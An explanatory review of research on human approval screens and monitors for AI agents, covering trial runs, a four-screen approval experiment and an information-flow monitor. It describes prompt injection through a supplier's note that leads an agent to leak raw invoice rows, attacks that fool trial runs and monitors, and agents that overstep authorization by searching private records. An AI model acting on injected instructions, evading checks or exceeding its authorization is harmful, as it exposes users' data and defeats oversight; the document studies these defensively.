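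The live display also reduced mental effort on the table task, but not on the letter task. Participants needed to read the code less when they could see what it did, particularly when it used unfamiliar functions. That is encouraging for approvers who can't read code, although everyone in the experiment could. The displayed values exposed the error only because the sample text happened to contain a tie.

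*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 20 people with experience of coding agents used either an agent's ordinary terminal log or a visual display of its steps to answer questions about what it had done and where it had gone wrong. They answered more accurately and quickly with the visual display. But the agent had already finished its work, and no one in either experiment had to allow or refuse an action.

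### What a trial run can miss

Observing a run is reliable evidence only about that run. If software tried a command in a copy, discarded the copy and then ran the command again for real, the second run could differ because of the date, a random choice or a new file. Caper avoids this by keeping the run it observed. A user who sees one harmless `make clean` and chooses "don't ask again" still faces the problem, because the agent's next edit may change what that command deletes.

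Some malicious programs check whether they are in a test environment and behave well until they leave it. If a system previews a command and then runs it again, such a program can do its damage in the second run. Caper keeps the files from the trial instead, and a program that behaved well in the trial has not harmed them, so an attacker would have to delay the damage. The attacker could also split it among several commands that each look harmless, or put misleading text in the output that the approver reads. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge these attacks, but neither of their benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

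People would also answer more slowly than Caper's approver, which typically took about three seconds. If a user edits the same files before returning an hour later, the software must either combine the two sets of changes or run the command again and produce a new report.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo anything outside the container, which is the firmest limit on trial runs. Caper therefore blocks the network, but a command that needs the network may then fail before it does anything worth reporting. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest sending the command's requests to a program that records them and returns placeholder answers. The approver could then see what the command tried to send, but not what it would have done with a real reply. For an email or a payment, sending the request is usually the whole action, so a trial run would reveal little more than a structured preview of the recipient,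 content or amount would.

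## An experiment comparing four approval screens

An email preview can show the right recipient and the right attachment without revealing a problem in how the agent made the attachment. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only", but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable.

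Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because an approver can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In the invoice example, an approver who opened the attachment might notice that it contained rows instead of totals. Opening the attachment would not reveal the violation if the user had forbidden any use of certain data, since an average computed from confidential salaries looks like any other number.

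Agents can also overstep without an attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut the user hadn't authorized. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents, these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The agents mostly overstepped by collecting too much data early on, which a later request to send the email wouldn't reveal.

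### What each screen showed

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment on what approvers should see in such cases. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| Screen | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Description | A short description of the action |
| Arguments | The description and the exact values the tool would receive |
| Log | All of that, the user's original instructions and a full list of events in order of time |
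| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the action's consequence |

The last screen is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which Hossain and colleagues designed. It shows the user's restriction and, below that, the file's history beside a card with the tool, file and recipient. The consequence statement about the raw invoice rows is just above the buttons. The screen highlights the two events that support the statement, and the approver can open them.

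The log also includes the event in which the agent selected the raw rows, but the approver has to notice it and connect it with the attachment. The ledger connects the two events for the approver. This adds no new facts, but picking two events out of a long history strongly hints at where to look.

After two practice rounds, each participant decided on 12 requests, six unsafe and six legitimate. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12 steps. A session took about 20 minutes.

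### Approvals, understanding and effort

| Screen | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

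Each approval rate is based on 120 decisions. The workload score comes from a six-item questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task.

People approved fewer unsafe requests and understood more with each successive screen, but they also needed more time. The typical decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the description, a difference of 17 seconds. That would add about 28 minutes over a hundred requests, so the ledger seems better suited to occasional risky actions than to routine commands. The ledger was about as demanding as the log and about five seconds faster (95% interval: 0.1 to 11 seconds).

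The Brier score measures how closely people's confidence matches their results. For each decision, researchers take the person's confidence as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the decision was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so a lower score means a closer match.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that confidence was better calibrated with the ledger than with the log. But most of the improvement in the score comes from people deciding correctly more often, in 80.8% of cases with the ledger compared with 77.5% with the log. If they had reported exactly those percentages as their confidence every time, the score would have fallen by 0.019, from 0.174 with the log to 0.155 with the ledger. The actual fall was 0.021. We therefore can't use the scores to rule out the kind of false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues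 found with a display that sped up review.

### Better judgment and more refusals

The published rates are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told unsafe requests from legitimate ones. With the ledger, people refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.70 and −1.07, so d′ is 1.77. The criterion c measures how much people leaned towards approval.

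| Screen | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Arguments | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones with the ledger than with the description, and they were also readier to refuse. If they had refused legitimate requests as often as they did with the ledger, but told the two kinds apart only as well as they did with the description (the same d′), they would have approved about 43% of unsafe requests. Unsafe approvals fell by 31 points between the description and the ledger, so the greater readiness to refuse accounts for roughly 12 of those points and better discrimination for the other 19.

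The change in readiness (c) is better established than the change in sensitivity (d′). If all the decisions were independent, the fall in c of 0.57 would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the rise in d′ of 0.52 would have one of about 0.28. The real uncertainty is probably greater. *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics* (Botella and Suero, 2019) warns that the usual formulas assume everyone in a group has the same sensitivity and threshold, which was untenable in most of the memory and attention studies it re-examined.

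Pooling everyone's decisions can also distort d′. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives an example about judging logical arguments that also applies to approvals. Suppose one person refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 50% of safe ones, and another refuses 31% and 7%. Each has a d′ of about 1, but together they refuse about 57% of unsafe requests and 28% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.76. If thresholds differed less from person to person with the ledger than with the description, the pooled d′ would rise even if nobody's judgment had improved. If they differed more, pooling could hide part of a real improvement.

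Averaging each person's d′ would probably be worse here. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) found in simulations that pooling was less biased when each person made fairly few decisions. With six requests of each kind, many people may have made no errors on one kind, so their d′ would have no finite value.

### More information and better organization

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the description to 29 with the ledger. Most of that fall, from 66 to 39, came from the additional information in the arguments and the log. The drop from 66 to 39 is 22.5 percentage points, and a rough calculation that treats decisions as independent puts the 95% interval at about 10 to 35 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

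Real users might benefit less from the log than participants did, because they wrote the instructions themselves and may remember them. Participants were judging requests made for somebody else, and the first two screens didn't include that person's instructions. The log also added both the instructions and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Even with only the description, participants seem to have had some clue to the cumulative violations. They refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests. If the mix was the same as for the later screens, 40 of the 120 were local violations and 80 were cumulative. Even if participants caught all 40 local violations, they also refused 14 cumulative ones, or 17.5%, compared with 8.3% of legitimate requests. The descriptions or the instructions to participants may have hinted at the problem.

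The evidence that organizing the information helps is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between scenarios. They estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval). If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals at all.

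The ledger's effect on legitimate approvals is also uncertain. The model's estimate is a fall of 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. Researchers would need about 455 independent decisions on unsafe requests for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%. At six decisions per person, that is 76 people per screen instead of 20.

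### Where the ledger helped

Hossain and colleagues also divided the unsafe requests into overlapping groups.

| Unsafe requests | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| In workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 (33%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Depending on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

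The ledger is mainly meant to connect a request with earlier steps, but the reduction was nearly as large for local violations, which don't require that connection. Perhaps people benefited from reading the restriction first, or from having a plain statement just above the buttons. The groups are too small to determine why.

The last row is disappointing, because approvers should need the ledger most in these cases. An agent might copy forbidden rows into a spreadsheet, make a chart from it and put the chart in a presentation. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account. But the ledger's 23% is close to its overall rate of 24.2%. The ledger and the log tied because people did better than usual with the log, which could easily be chance with 30 decisions.

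### How the monitor traces data

The consequence statement depends on a monitor that records the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their effects. It never relies on the agent's own account. For each file, the monitor keeps a list of the sources from which the contents may have come. When an agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the list L(z′) must include everything on the inputs' lists:

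L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the agent reads the raw invoice rows and writes `report.csv` from them, the file's list includes those rows, and so does the list of any file the agent makes from `report.csv`. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor determines which data would reach which recipients and checks this against the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown". Participants never saw these results.

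A list of sources isn't enough to enforce "summary totals only", because a proper summary also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check what the agent did with those rows. The statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" has the same problem, because it could be true of a file of totals that the user wanted to send, and an approver who read it might refuse the file.

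The inheritance rule can also make too much look sensitive. A language model's output could draw on anything the model has read, so a cautious tracker marks the output with every source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this sound but possibly too conservative, and describes an alternative that finds which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated the build-up of these marks, known as label creep, and found that better system design reduces it but can't eliminate it. If nearly every file eventually has a sensitive source, telling approvers that a file has one will no longer help them.

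Participants in the experiment saw only correct statements, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately. Out of 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. These are good results for a test in which half the actions were violations, but if only 1 in 100 were, about 82% of the monitor's alarms would be false.

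The monitor caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Other automated checkers also miss some cumulative risks. *StepGuard* (2026) attributes 17.5% of the unsafe cases its checker missed to risks that spread over several steps.

Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor or made its task harder:

| Test | Cumulative violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 69 of 80 (86%) |
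| No links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| No accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Some events missing from the record | 51 of 80 (64%) |

Without the user's restriction, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own instructions.

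The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small language models as agents, each making 120 runs that included an attack. Blocking every "violation" and "unknown" cut the number of runs with an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

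### Rare attacks and wrong statements

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages. People using any of the four screens might likewise approve a larger share of unsafe requests in real use than they did in the experiment.

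A realistic mix is hard to test. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing emails that also used equal numbers of malicious and legitimate messages, notes that realistic proportions would require people to judge far more emails. If 1 in 100 requests were unsafe, each participant in the ledger experiment would have to judge 600 requests to see six unsafe ones, which would take five and a half hours at the ledger's median time.

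Even if the approval rates stayed the same, the tradeoff would change with the share of requests that are unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, people using the ledger would approve about 31 fewer unsafe requests than people using the description. They would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones, or about 19 for each unsafe approval prevented.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they had nothing of their own at risk. Professionals who review requests all day might know more but pay less attention. The researchers don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random, which matters with only 20 people per screen. They also didn't register their analysis in advance, so they could have chosen how to analyse the data after seeing it. They call the results exploratory.

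They name wrong or incomplete consequence statements as the next thing to test. The monitor missed 7 violations in 120 in its own test. Suppose it does so again, and approvers trust the resulting screens and approve all seven, but handle the rest as participants did. The ledger's unsafe approval rate would then rise from 24.2% to about 28.6%, which would remove about half of its advantage over the log.

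None of the screens added a rationale written by the agent. It's unclear from the paper whether an agent or a developer wrote the first screen's short description. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fluent rationale raises approvals, or whether exact facts protect people from a misleading one. In the invoice example, the agent could truthfully write, "The auditor needs this report to finish the review." Adding that sentence to the description for some participants and to the ledger for others would test both.
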